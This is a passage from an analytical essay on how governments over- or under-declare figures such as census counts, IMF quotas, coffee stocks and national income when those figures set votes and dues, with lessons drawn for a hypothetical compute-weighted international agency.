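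The Census Bureau's *U.S. Marshals Overcame Hardships and Challenges to Count 3,929,214 People* (2020) reports that each marshal received between $100 and $500 for the first census, in 1790, and had to post the returns in two public places so that residents could correct them before he submitted them. Residents could still mislead a marshal, and local officials could make his work harder, so a state's attitude might have mattered in the way Madison said. But a reasonably accurate census would not show that opposing incentives had worked, since federal officers did the counting and residents could check it.

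### Nigeria's censuses of 1962 and 1963

In Nigeria's first censuses after independence, by contrast, a high count brought a region mainly benefits. *Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021) explains that the government used the results to allocate seats in the federal parliament and to distribute revenue and services.

The last colonial census, in 1952–53, counted 31.5 million people, more than half of them in the Northern Region. Enumerators probably missed many others, and Adepoju and Ebigbola (1979), in *Nigeria*, link the undercount partly to fear of taxation. By the 1960s, people instead associated the size of their community with revenue and representation, and many travelled to their home areas to be counted there.

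| Region | 1962 (millions) | 1963 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| East | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| West, including the new Mid-West | 10.0 | 12.8 |
| Lagos | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 45.6 | 55.6 |

The 1962 census put slightly less than half the population in the North, and a federal election was due in 1964. Southern politicians applauded the result and northern ones rejected it, according to the National Population Commission's *Census Enumeration*, whose figures for that year are slightly lower. The prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, cancelled the census and appointed a new board to run another.

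The second count, in November 1963, found 10 million more people than the first, eighteen months earlier. The North's count rose by 7.3 million, and it regained its majority. The new figures led to a constitutional crisis and a court case, but the government kept them. Country Studies' *Census History* calculates that the population would have had to grow by 5.8 per cent a year since the colonial census to reach them, which it calls "virtually impossible". Demographers later put the 1963 population between 44.8 and 47.9 million, so the official total was 16 to 24 per cent too high.

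Some communities may also have tried to look poorer than they were. One man told Serra and Jerven in 2019 that, according to his father, people on Lagos Island vandalised public taps shortly before the 1963 census. They also put tombstones back on a playground that had once been a cemetery, apparently hoping that enumerators would report a lack of amenities. The story is second-hand, but it fits a system in which a large population and poor services could both attract government money.

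Most scholars accept that communities inflated the figures systematically. The demographer Paul Olusanya disagreed and argued that illiteracy and underdevelopment would have spoiled the data even without political rivalry. Weak administration can explain a bad count, but it does not easily explain why the North's figure rose by almost a third in eighteen months while the East's did not move. The comparison with the United States cannot show that a regular tax would have kept Nigeria's figures down, because the two countries also differed in who did the counting and how well they could do it. Putting a new national board in charge of the count in 1963 did not prevent the inflation.

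## Fund quotas and Bank subscriptions at Bretton Woods

A Nigerian region could have wanted a higher count for the seats, the money or both, and historians can rarely tell which. These motives are easier to separate at the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944. Delegates from 44 countries met there to found the International Monetary Fund, which would lend foreign currency to members that ran short of it, and the World Bank, which would finance reconstruction and development. Each government bargained over its share in both. A larger share brought more votes in either institution, but it brought a right to borrow more only in the Fund.

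### What a share brought and what it cost

A member's share in the Fund was its quota, an amount in dollars. Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of quota. It paid in a sum equal to its quota. The gold portion was 25 per cent of the quota or 10 per cent of the member's official holdings of gold and US dollars, whichever was smaller, and the rest was in its own currency. In return, the member could use its own currency to buy other currencies from the Fund, normally up to a quarter of its quota each year, until the Fund held twice the quota in that member's currency. A member with a quota of $1.2 billion therefore had 12,250 votes, could normally draw up to $300 million a year, and owed at most $300 million in gold.

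Members of the Bank subscribed to shares of $100,000 each (OMB.report, *Bretton Woods Agreement Act*) and again had 250 votes plus one for every share. According to Raymond Mikesell, a US Treasury economist who advised the conference's quota committee, the Bank could lend out 20 per cent of a subscription and could call on the other 80 per cent only to meet its own obligations (Mikesell, *Essays in International Finance*, 1994). He adds that only 2 per cent of the subscription was due in gold and that each member could veto the lending of its own currency.

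A larger subscription to the Bank did not entitle a country to larger loans. A government that hoped to borrow had reason to want the Bank to have plenty of capital, but to want other members to supply it.

The 250 basic votes protected small countries. Harry Dexter White, the Treasury official who drafted the American plans for both institutions, insisted that the many small members have at least 10 per cent of the voting power, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024). If all 44 countries had joined, basic votes would have made up 11 per cent of the votes in each institution.

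### The two schedules

The Fund's Articles list the quotas, and a page in the National Library of New Zealand's collection lists the Bank subscriptions. The vote shares below assume that all 44 countries joined.

| Country | Fund quota ($m) | Bank subscription ($m) | Share of Fund votes | Share of Bank votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 3,175 | 28.0% | 31.4% |
| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 1,200 | 12.4% | 12.0% |
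| China | 550 | 600 | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Brazil | 150 | 105 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Mexico | 90 | 65 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Greece | 40 | 25 | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Sixteen countries had a Bank subscription equal to their Fund quota. Only the United States, China and Canada subscribed more to the Bank than to the Fund, and 25 countries subscribed less. Those 25 included all 19 Latin American republics, whose combined figure was $489.5 million in the Fund and $335.5 million in the Bank. Their share of the votes was 9.7 per cent in the Fund and 7.9 per cent in the Bank.

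The Latin American delegates had argued that developing countries should contribute less capital to the Bank. They were willing to give up votes in return, but the schedules don't show how much each government valued those votes. Eight of the 19 subscribed exactly 70 per cent of their Fund quota and nine exactly 40 per cent, which suggests that negotiators applied common ratios.

The smallest countries also gave up very few votes by subscribing less to the Bank. Honduras subscribed 60 per cent less to the Bank than to the Fund, but still had 260 votes in the Bank, compared with 275 in the Fund, because nearly all of its votes were basic ones. A compute agency that gave every member a large block of basic votes would similarly weaken a small state's reason to over-declare.

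### The Soviet Union's $1.2 billion

The Soviet delegation wanted a large share in the Fund and a smaller one in the Bank. The Treasury first calculated a Soviet Fund quota of $763 million, which rose to $900 million in a list of January 1944. Negotiations at Bretton Woods raised it to $1.2 billion, just below Britain's $1.3 billion. White wanted each country's Bank subscription to equal its Fund quota. The Soviet delegation refused to subscribe more than $900 million to the Bank or to accept a lower Fund quota.

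American and British delegates replied that the difference would hardly cost Moscow anything. Under the Bank's rules, subscribing another $300 million meant paying $6 million in gold and $54 million in roubles that the Bank could lend only with Soviet consent. The Bank could call on the remaining $240 million if it could not meet its obligations. The Soviet share of Bank votes would be 12.0 per cent with the higher subscription and 9.3 per cent with the lower one.

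When diplomatic pressure on Moscow failed, the United States raised its subscription by $425 million, China by $50 million and Canada by $25 million. These increases covered the Soviet shortfall of $300 million and the $200 million by which the Latin American countries and six others had reduced their subscriptions. At the closing session, the US Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, announced that Moscow would accept $1.2 billion after all. The three countries kept their increases, so the Bank's total rose from $8.8 billion to $9.1 billion.

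If the refusal was sincere, the Soviet government valued 2.7 points of the Bank's votes at less than the gold and liability that came with them. But it may have been testing whether another country would pay, and the United States did. Mikesell assumes that the delegation had orders from Moscow and gives no reason for the change of mind. The delegation signed the conference's Final Act, but the Soviet Union never joined either institution, so it never paid for any votes.

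The Soviet Union also objected to the Fund's reporting rules, which required members to disclose their gold, trade and national income. The conference transcripts record Soviet opposition to reporting gold holdings and several other statistics, according to Swiss Derivatives Review's *Bretton Woods transcripts discovered* (2013), and Mikesell recalls that the Russians guarded their reserve figures like their most important military secrets. A state that was as secretive about its data centres would see the declaration itself as a burden, even if it paid no fee.

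### Other reasons for wanting a smaller share

Expected borrowing can explain much of the difference between the schedules. A larger Fund quota gave a government that was short of foreign currency the right to draw more of it, while a larger Bank subscription gave it no similar right. Such a government might have wanted a larger quota and resisted a larger subscription even if it cared equally about votes in both institutions.

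A country's reserves also affected the quota it wanted. South Africa and Venezuela held a lot of gold and dollars and preferred low Fund quotas, because they would have to pay a quarter of any quota in gold. A country with small reserves paid 10 per cent of them instead, so it had a reason to seek a larger quota, which would not increase its gold payment.

War damage is a weaker explanation. The Soviet delegation asked for lower gold payments for the countries that had suffered most, and one of the Bank's purposes was to restore economies "destroyed or disrupted by war" (IBRD, 1944). Greece and Yugoslavia, which had been occupied, subscribed less to the Bank than to the Fund. But so did every country in Latin America, where there had been little fighting, while Poland, Norway and the Netherlands, also occupied, subscribed the same amount to both.

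The Fund and the Bank differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show how much governments valued votes. The comparison does suggest that many governments wanted large Fund quotas for more than the votes, because the Bank allocated votes by the same formula and they asked to subscribe less to it. A percentage point of the Bank's votes required a subscription of roughly $100 million, of which only $2 million was in gold. National prestige complicates the inference about quotas, because governments cared about their country's rank in the Fund whether or not they used their votes.

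Mikesell thought it "illogical and unnecessary" to use a single quota for three purposes. He would have based drawing rights on foreign trade and the variability of exports, contributions on reserves and the balance of payments, and votes on economic and political importance. Separating them would have let negotiators change a country's votes without changing its contribution, though governments could still have misreported any of these figures.

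### Fitting a formula to a ranking

In April 1943, White asked Mikesell for a quota formula based on national income, gold and dollar holdings, and foreign trade. He also told Mikesell that the formula should give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union. President Roosevelt and his secretary of state had agreed on this ranking of the four main allies.

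After four days and dozens of trials, Mikesell settled on

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Y is national income, R is gold and dollar holdings, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports, and X is average exports. Suppose a country has an income of $10 billion, reserves, imports and exports of $1 billion each, and an export variation of $0.5 billion. Its quota would be $440 million. Raising the estimate of its income by 10 per cent would increase the quota to $458 million and give the country about 180 more votes.

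National income estimates were easy to adjust because only the United States and Britain had official figures. For the rest of the 34 countries on his list, Mikesell estimated income from sources such as wage rates, family spending and tax data. He admits to "a certain amount of freedom" in making these estimates to yield the quotas White wanted. He put Soviet income at $32 billion, which accounted for at least $640 million of the Soviet Union's $763 million quota.

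He could not plausibly rank France below China, because he would have had to assume that French income was less than half of Britain's, when the available information put it at two-thirds or more. A proper calculation would have given France $700–800 million and China $350 million. The Treasury left France out of its first list and later raised China's quota arbitrarily to $600 million. The conference gave China $550 million and France $450 million. When the head of the French delegation, Pierre Mendès-France, demanded an explanation, Morgenthau told him that Roosevelt had promised China fourth place.

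An official of one government chose the weights and estimated other countries' incomes to match a ranking his president had already approved, so none of this was over-declaring. Auditors checking every national report would have found nothing wrong with the formula, and many countries had no official income figure to check. Audits would not settle a dispute over H100-equivalents either.

Delegates came closest to declaring their own figures during a recess of the quota committee, when several asked Mikesell what data he had used for their countries and a few gave him newer figures. He recalculated their quotas, and the changes were usually small. White had told him to keep the formula secret. Copies were circulating, but a delegate who had not seen one could not work out how much a false figure would raise his country's quota. Mikesell believes that publishing the formula would have brought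 in better national data. Publication would also have let every government see which figures to exaggerate.

Governments could have had reasons both to overstate and to understate their gold. Under Mikesell's formula, an extra dollar of declared reserves raised a member's quota by at least five cents. Under the payment rule, it also raised the gold due by ten cents if the member's payment depended on its holdings. But the conference fixed the quotas before the Fund asked members for the holdings that would determine their gold payments, so a government could have used a high figure when negotiating its quota and a low one when its payment was set.

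### The quota dispute in 2026

The Fund still uses a formula, but with different weights. GDP counts for 50 per cent, economic openness for 30, economic variability for 15 and reserves for 5, according to Pogled.info's *Прагът от 15 процента*, a Bulgarian commentary critical of US policy. The GDP figure combines GDP at market exchange rates, weighted at 60 per cent, with GDP at purchasing-power parity, weighted at 40 per cent, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

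Governments argue over that blend because it affects their ranking. Measured by purchasing power, China produced 19.6 per cent of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.8 per cent, according to Pogled.info. At market exchange rates, the United States still ranks ahead of China, with about a quarter of world output. The United States has 16.5 per cent of the Fund's votes, enough to veto major decisions, which need 85 per cent. It would lose that veto if its votes followed purchasing-power GDP alone. Changing the measure could therefore shift more power than most governments could gain by falsifying their accounts.

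But the formula only guides negotiations, and members' actual shares have barely moved in recent years. The latest completed quota review, the sixteenth, would raise each quota by 50 per cent and leave the distribution of votes unchanged, as *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) explains. The Fund approved the increase in 2023, but it had not taken effect by April 2026, when the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was hoping the US Congress would approve it (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*, 2026).

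Any redistribution has to wait for the seventeenth review. The Fund had aimed to develop a possible approach by June 2025, according to the Bretton Woods Committee. In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS group of emerging economies called for the Fund's governance to reflect changes in the world economy, as the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported. In October, China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked for firm deadlines and an immediate revision of the formula, according to Pogled.info.

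Brazil's position shows how much the cost of a larger share matters. In 1944, it accepted fewer votes in the Bank in exchange for a smaller subscription. In 2026, Georgieva said that Brazil did not need the Fund's loans, yet its government was still pressing for a redistribution of votes. Brazil must therefore value influence and standing apart from borrowing. But a larger quota now costs a government little. Mikesell points out that the member receives a matching claim on the Fund's reserves and need not pay for the increase out of its budget.

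## Export, stock and production figures in the coffee agreements

Between 1962 and 1989, a series of International Coffee Agreements let members limit how much coffee each exporting country could sell. Exporters bargained over their shares, as governments had at Bretton Woods. The Bretton Woods shares depended partly on one official's estimates of national incomes, whereas part of each coffee exporter's share followed figures that outsiders could check, because coffee crosses borders in numbered parcels and sits in warehouses in bags. The International Coffee Organization in London administered the limits and could compare records from both ends of a sale, because importing countries were also members.

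### What exports and stocks decided

The *International Coffee Agreement 1983* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1986) gave exporters 1,000 votes between them and importers another 1,000. Every member had up to five basic votes, and some small exporters had a few more. The larger exporters divided the rest of the exporters' votes, roughly 800, in proportion to their average exports to importing members over the previous four calendar years. No member could hold more than 400 votes.

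Each member paid dues in proportion to its votes, so a member with 5 per cent of the 2,000 votes paid 5 per cent of the budget. The four-state compute example uses the same shared-budget rule.

Export quotas mattered more to most exporters than votes or dues. Each year the organisation's Council, on which every member sat, set a global quota for sales to importing members. Small exporters received a fixed share. From October 1984 the larger exporters divided the rest, 70 per cent according to their "basic quotas" and 30 per cent according to the coffee they held in stock.

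A basic quota is an exporter's baseline, and the rule for setting it changed. The *International Coffee Agreement, 1976* (United Nations, 1976) started from each exporter's average sales to importing members between 1968/69 and 1971/72. If quotas first came into effect in 1977/78, an exporter could instead use its 1976/77 exports, provided they were higher, so that year's figure could raise its baseline but not lower it. An exporter with an average of 1 million bags would get a baseline of 1.3 million if it shipped 1.3 million in 1976/77, and would keep 1 million if it shipped only 700,000.

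| Figure | What it decided | Figure that favoured the exporter |
|---|---|---|
| Exports while quotas were off | Votes, dues and, under the 1976 agreement, the later baseline | Usually high |
| Exports while quotas applied | Votes, dues and whether the exporter had kept to its quota | High for votes, low for dues and to hide excess sales |
| Stocks | 30 per cent of the annual quota | High |

The 1983 agreement left basic quotas to negotiation in the Council, which had to approve them by two-thirds majorities of both the exporters' and the importers' votes. If exports followed the quota shares for 1983/84, Brazil would have had about 250 of the exporters' 1,000 votes and Colombia about 135. Together, but not alone, they could have blocked any distribution. Blocking was risky because all quotas lapsed if the Council failed to agree, unless it decided otherwise. Exporters with many votes could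 thus protect their quotas, and those quotas supported the exports that earned them votes.

### What a million extra bags would bring

Under the stock rule, the gains and losses from a higher figure can be compared directly. Suppose the larger exporters have 50 million bags of quota to divide, 15 million in proportion to stocks and the rest in proportion to basic quotas. One exporter has 10 per cent of the basic quotas and holds 4 million of the 40 million bags in stock. Its quota is 5 million bags, including 1.5 million for its stocks.

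If the organisation verifies another 1 million bags in the exporter's warehouses and stocks elsewhere stay the same, the exporter has 5 million of the 41 million bags. Its quota for stocks rises by about 329,000 bags to 1.83 million. Each extra bag lets it export about a third of a bag more that year, and again every year that the stocks remain.

When an exporter reports larger stocks, its dues do not change at first, because they depend on votes and votes depend on past exports. After four years of higher exports, it has about five more votes. The German parliament's *Internationales Kaffee-Übereinkommen von 1976* put West Germany's yearly dues under the 1976 agreement at around 300,000 marks. If the exporter had been paying the same amount, its dues would rise by about 19,000 marks, or 6 pfennigs for each additional bag it could export. Levies for market promotion and for checking stocks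 would add something, but dues this small could not discourage an exporter from reporting larger stocks.

Other parts of the rule did more to limit the gain. Unless the Council set a different limit, no member could receive more than 40 per cent of the quota allocated by stocks. In the example this is 6 million bags, and an exporter already at that limit would gain nothing from a higher count. A quota is also of little use to a country without coffee to fill it, so a false million bags would be worth more to a country with a large unreported surplus than to one with empty warehouses. In the four-state compute example, by contrast, a false unit brings the same votes whatever the state holds.

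Large stocks could also hurt exporters as a group. The Council had to consider stocks when it set the price range that triggered changes in quotas, and high stocks were an argument for a lower range. But a lower range would affect every exporter, while the extra quota went to the exporter with the larger stock count. Only a very large exporter would have had much reason to weigh the risk of a lower range against the extra quota.

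### How the organisation counted stocks

The International Coffee Organization checked the stock figures that exporters declared. According to its *Glossary Of Terms Used*, verifiers counted the bags in designated warehouses at the end of each country's crop year and checked the paperwork. Exporters paid for the counts through a special fund, in proportion to their exports to importing members. A member that fell six months behind on its payments lost its votes in the Council, and after another 45 days the executive director could stop it from exporting the coffee on which it owed the levy.

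Inspectors who count stocks can catch over-declaring more easily than under-declaring, because an exporter must show them every bag it claims, but nobody can search every shed for bags it has left out. This was enough for the stock rule, since exporters had a reason to over-declare and hardly any to under-declare. Krähmer and Strausz's taxpayer faces the same asymmetry, and so would a state that had to show inspectors its chips. Nobody can count oil reserves this way, because they lie underground.

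Even verified stocks could be inflated. The count left out coffee still held by growers, in transit or in local shops. A government could therefore raise its verified stocks by moving beans from farms to a designated warehouse before the count, without reporting any coffee that did not exist. Similarly, if a compute register left out clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or less, a state could raise its figure by moving chips from small clusters into one building.

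Verifiers also had to exclude coffee that was not of exportable quality, which required judgement as well as counting. Accurate counts did not discourage exporters from building up real stocks, because a country could earn a larger quota by storing more coffee. Under a compute-weighted rule, a state could similarly earn votes by buying more chips.

### Certificates that importers could check

The organisation could use mirror statistics for exports, which are the trading partner's records of the same transactions. An agency in the exporting country issued a certificate of origin for every shipment, giving its weight and destination. Each parcel also carried a unique mark combining codes for the country, the exporter and the parcel.

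When quotas applied, the organisation could also limit the certificates. It issued each country export stamps to match its quota, and the country attached enough stamps to each certificate to cover the shipment's weight. Importing members had to turn away coffee arriving without a valid certificate. The organisation then checked the documents for forged certificates and counterfeit stamps.

This system could expose errors in either direction. If an exporter issued a certificate for 1,000 bags to Hamburg and the bags never arrived, it had over-declared, which the organisation called a "fictitious shipment". If 1,000 bags reached Hamburg without a certificate, the exporter had under-declared, and this was an "undeclared shipment". An exporter could make either error without help, but it needed a forger or a customs officer in another country to make the importer's record match its own.

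Importers had to demand certificates only while quotas applied. Yet the 1976 agreement used exports during periods without quotas, as recorded on certificates, to set later baselines. The check was therefore weakest when exporters could gain most from over-declaring, although importers still had to help the organisation collect and verify the certificates that did arrive. The 1983 agreement allowed the Council to make certificates compulsory in periods without quotas too.

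Sales to non-members left another gap, because they did not count towards an exporter's quota and non-members had no duty to collect certificates. An exporter that had used up its quota could send coffee to a non-member, and a trader might then ship it on to a member. In effect, the exporter would have over-declared its sales to non-members and under-declared its sales to members. The 1983 agreement forbade governments to let exporters offer non-members better terms than members. When Switzerland signed, it declared that the control system would work properly only if the Council ensured "full compliance" with that ban.

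The penalty for exceeding a quota was mild. The Council deducted 110 per cent of the excess from the exporter's later quotas, so a country that shipped 100,000 bags too many lost 110,000 later. If a bag was worth the same in both periods, this deduction alone could deter excess shipments only if the comparison of certificates caught more than 91 per cent of them. From the third offence on, the country also lost its votes until the Council had decided whether to expel it.

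### Forecasts that became limits

An exporting country that expected to fall short of its quota was also supposed to declare the shortfall early, so that others could sell the missing coffee that year. Under the 1976 agreement, a country that did so within six months received an addition to its next annual quota equal to 30 per cent of the amount it had both declared and left unsold.

An exporter with a quota of 1 million bags but only 900,000 to sell would gain 30,000 bags of quota for the following year by declaring the shortfall of 100,000, and would give up only quota it could not have used. An exporter with the full million could make the same declaration, but to collect the reward it would have to hold back 100,000 bags it could have sold, a tenth of its sales. A rule can therefore make an honest declaration attractive without anyone inspecting the crop.

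The 1983 agreement dropped the reward and penalised countries that did not declare their shortfalls. If a country had not declared its shortfall by the sixth month, the organisation added the amount of the shortfall to the following year's quota and gave it only to exporters without undeclared shortfalls.

Under both versions, exporters still had a second reason to keep quiet, because a low forecast could lead to a low quota. Jamaica described such a case in a declaration when it signed the 1983 agreement. As one of the smallest producers, it had for years been allowed to export up to 40,000 bags. In the 1982 negotiations it received a quota of 17,388 bags, equal to its projected exports for 1982/83. Jamaica protested that it had planned the development of its Blue Mountain coffee area around the old figure, and announced that it would ask for more. It is unclear from the declaration who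 made the projection, which may have been accurate. Still, a forecast for one year had reduced Jamaica's quota by 57 per cent, and other exporters could see that a modest forecast might reduce theirs. Malawi also complained that its quota was too small for its present and future production.

Angola had a special arrangement that avoided part of this problem. Each July it told the organisation how much coffee it expected to have for export, and that amount became its quota if the executive director confirmed it. As long as the amount was below the quota that the 1976 rules would have given it, Angola was exempt from later cuts. If it declared more, it lost the exemption and came under the ordinary rules. Angola therefore had a reason not to exaggerate a small crop, and it could return to the ordinary system when its exports recovered.

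### What a larger export figure brings under the 2022 agreement

The coffee agreements no longer set export quotas, and export figures now decide less. The *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024), which members adopted in June 2022, still gives exporters 1,000 votes as a group and importers another 1,000. Each member has five basic votes. Exporters divide the rest of their votes according to their exports over the previous four calendar years, half by volume and half by value.

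Dues no longer depend directly on votes. They depend on a member's share of all members' combined exports and imports, measured half by volume and half by value. Most exporters still pay more if they report more, but a member with less than 0.25 per cent of the total trade pays a minimum of 0.25 per cent of the budget. An exporter with 0.1 per cent of the trade could therefore double its reported exports and gain a vote or two without paying more.

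Using value also gives governments another figure to dispute. A customs officer can count bags, but their value depends on an invoice that the buyer and seller can adjust.

Few governments would falsify their trade statistics to gain a vote or two, particularly in a Council that first tries to decide by consensus. A government may also see no reason to report a figure at all, since it has so little to gain from a high or low one.

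### Sending no figures

The International Coffee Organization's *Report on compliance with the provision of statistical data* (August 2025) rates members on how completely and promptly they report. Exporters report in 11 categories, including exports, production and stocks. Their average score was 27.1 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent a year earlier. Twenty-three exporting members sent nothing, and 19 sent at least some data. The average among those that reported was 63.1 per cent.

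An exporter that invented every figure but sent them all on time would score 100 per cent, because the score does not measure accuracy. The organisation separately noted significant inconsistencies in the data from five of the 19 reporting exporters. Inconsistent figures can come from poor record-keeping as easily as from deceit, and a carefully falsified report would be consistent.

Stocks once determined 30 per cent of an exporter's quota, but they are now among the figures that members report least. The average score for opening stocks was 16.8 per cent. The end of quotas may partly explain this, but the organisation introduced its current indicators only in 2017/18, so they cannot show whether exporters reported stocks more when their quotas depended on them.

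Some governments withhold data deliberately. The 2025 paper mentions that members are reluctant to disclose certain sensitive data, and that others no longer collect what the rules require. The International Coffee Organization's *Progress report on achieving the objectives of the 2007 Agreement* (2019) found more ordinary causes, such as understaffed statistical offices, changes of personnel and the number of reports required. It also found that informal trade across land borders could lead countries to under-report exports unintentionally. Lack of effort or staff probably accounts for much of the missing data, since exporters scored lowest on retail prices, at 7.7 per cent, and those prices are public.

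Whatever its reasons, a government can also report nothing, which has advantages over both over-declaring and under-declaring. It can't be caught in a false statement, and if the organisation has to fill in the missing figure, the government can wait to see whether it likes the result. The coffee secretariat already supplements late or missing data from other sources. If the Council uses those figures to allocate votes, an exporter that reports nothing still keeps its share of the votes.

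Importers' records make some of these outside estimates fairly good. Importing members scored 97 per cent for their import data in 2025, so the organisation can often tell what an exporter that does not report has sold to them. It cannot track sales to non-members in the same way, and members accounted for only about two-thirds of world consumption in 2019, after the United States had withdrawn. Import records also do not show how much coffee remains in an exporter's warehouses.

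The 2022 agreement suspends votes only for dues unpaid after six months, not for missing statistics. When a member doesn't supply statistics, the Council may ask for an explanation and arrange technical help. If the member still supplies none after two years and doesn't explain why, the Council may take unspecified "initiatives" to obtain them. The coffee figures therefore cannot show directly whether the threat of losing votes would persuade governments to report.

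The threat of losing votes may not influence some members, however. The 2025 counts include members that the Council had already suspended, whom such a threat would not affect. A government that puts little value on votes might welcome suspension if it also ended the government's obligations. In the four-state example, a state that valued a percentage point of the votes at $0.5 million paid twice what its votes were worth to it. The coffee rules come close to letting such a state escape its obligations. Members without votes still owe dues, but once the Council has suspended a member with more than 21 months of arrears, it charges no new dues until that member returns. The member still owes its earlier debt.

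The 1983 agreement had a stronger penalty for members that failed to supply the required statistics. After a warning, the executive director could withhold a member's export stamps unless the Council objected. While quotas applied, coffee without stamps could not enter the main markets, so the member risked losing sales. Even a government with no interest in votes would want to protect those sales.

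A compute agency without control over anything so valuable could still discourage states from reporting nothing by using a low outside estimate for votes and a high one for fees. Suppose the state with 30 units doesn't report, and estimates of its compute range from 25 to 40. The agency counts 25 units for its votes, which reduces its share from 30 to 26.3 per cent, and charges it for 40 at $1 million each, which adds $10 million to its bill. If each percentage point of the vote is worth $2 million, the state loses about $17.4 million compared with an honest declaration.

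The state would then have a reason to submit a declaration, but not necessarily an accurate one, so the agency would still need audits. The agency would also be charging governments that were willing to report but lacked the staff, unless it first offered them technical help like that provided under the 2022 coffee agreement.

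## National income and the UN scale of assessments

Each member of the United Nations has one vote in the General Assembly, and its national income affects only what it pays. In the four-state compute example, a state whose votes did not depend on its declaration would do best by declaring nothing. UN members likewise have a reason to report a low income and, within the UN, no reason to report a high one. Yet open falsification seems rare, and governments argue mostly about exchange rates, territory and other questions of method.

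A state's payments affect its vote in the UN General Assembly only if it falls far enough into arrears. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote once its arrears reach what it owed for the previous two years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. Afghanistan and Venezuela had no vote for this reason in June 2024.

### From income to a bill

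The scale of assessments lists the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each member pays. The General Assembly adopts it for three years at a time, on the advice of an 18-member Committee on Contributions. The *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the method behind the scale for 2025 to 2027.

The calculation starts from gross national income (GNI), the total income of a country's residents. UN statisticians convert each year's figure into US dollars, normally at market exchange rates. They run the whole calculation twice, once with average income for 2020 to 2022 and once with average income for 2017 to 2022, then average the results.

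For countries below the World Bank's high-income line, the statisticians then subtract 12.5 per cent of external debt from each year's income, assuming that a country repays its debt over eight years. A country with an income of $100 billion and external debt of $40 billion would therefore count as having an income of $95 billion.

A larger reduction goes to countries whose income per head is below the world average. If y is a country's income per head after the debt deduction and T is the world average, its share falls by

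0.8 × (1 − y/T)

A country with half the average income per head gets a 40 per cent reduction. Countries above the average, except the United States, make up the difference.

Finally, the scale sets a minimum rate of 0.001 per cent and a maximum of 22 per cent, or 0.01 per cent for the least developed countries. Only the United States reaches the 22 per cent maximum. Its rate would otherwise be 25.283 per cent, and most other members share the 3.283-point difference.

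These steps cut India's rate to about a third of its share of world income. That share was 3.153 per cent, and the debt deduction reduced it to 3.112 per cent. India's income per head was about $2,070, or 82 per cent below the average of roughly $11,700, so the low-income reduction cut its share by about 66 per cent, to 1.052 per cent. India then absorbed part of what the two ceilings took off other states' rates, which raised its own rate to 1.106 per cent. It paid $35.18 million in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

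| Member | Share of world income | Rate, 2022–2024 | Rate, 2025–2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976% | 22.000% | 22.000% |
| China | 18.448% | 15.254% | 20.004% |
| Japan | 5.500% | 8.033% | 6.930% |
| Germany | 4.521% | 6.111% | 5.692% |
| United Kingdom | 3.170% | 4.375% | 3.991% |
| France | 3.064% | 4.318% | 3.858% |
| Italy | 2.234% | 3.189% | 2.813% |
| Canada | 2.021% | 2.628% | 2.543% |

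The UN General Assembly adopted these rates in its resolution *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) on 24 December 2024, by 157 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. It also asked the Committee to review the method and report back by the Assembly's autumn 2027 session. The next scale, for 2028 to 2030, is due at the end of 2027.

The UN Committee on Contributions has not settled on any reform. In June 2025 it put off a decision on every element of the method until its next meeting, which it set for 1 to 19 June 2026 (UN Committee on Contributions, *Sessions*). The only figures for 2026 on its website are about payments. By 1 October, 143 members had paid their regular-budget dues in full (UN Committee on Contributions, *Contributions received for 2026 for the United Nations Regular Budget*, 2026).

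### What a lower income would save

Each percentage point on the scale cost about $31.8 million in 2026, based on Poland's rate of 0.831 per cent and its bill of $26.5 million. For most rich countries, under-declaring income by 1 per cent would therefore cut the bill by about 1 per cent.

Poorer countries would save proportionally more by under-declaring, because a lower declared income reduces their share and also increases their low-income reduction. India would cut its bill by about 1.4 per cent for each 1 per cent it under-declared, and a country just below the world average by about 1.8 per cent. If India had reported 10 per cent less income in every base year, hiding around $290 billion a year, its rate would have fallen by about 13 per cent, saving it roughly $4.7 million a year.

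Some members would save nothing by modestly under-declaring their income. The United States would have to under-declare by more than 16 per cent before its share fell below the ceiling. Bangladesh has 0.46 per cent of world income but pays 0.01 per cent of the UN budget, because it is one of the eight least developed countries that benefit from the lower ceiling. Before that ceiling was applied, its rate was about 17 times as high, so a modest understatement would not change its bill. The 14 countries that the minimum rate raises to 0.001 per cent have no reason to under-declare either.

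Countries near the world average have the most to gain. A country just below it gets almost no reduction, while one just above it has to help pay for other countries' reductions. In the UN Committee on Contributions' illustration, crossing the average raises a country's rate by 13.6 per cent. China crossed it in the three-year calculation for the new scale. Its share of world income had grown by 10.6 per cent since the previous scale, but its rate rose by 31.1 per cent, which the Committee attributes to both China's growth and its crossing the average. Based on the Committee's 13.6 per cent figure, staying below the average in that one calculation would have saved China roughly $40 million a year.

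The same income figure also affects what a state owes for peacekeeping, because the UN uses the scale as a starting point for those dues. A state that understates its income therefore saves on peacekeeping as well as on the regular budget. China's share of peacekeeping dues was 23.8 per cent in 2025, according to the United Nations.

### Exchange rates, revisions and disputed territory

Governments usually supply the income figures in their own currencies. By June 2024, 104 of the 193 members had returned the UN's questionnaire for 2022. UN statisticians took figures for another 53 from the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and other official sources, and estimated the remaining 36, mostly from official output figures. A government that sends no figures still gets a bill, although it might hope for a low estimate.

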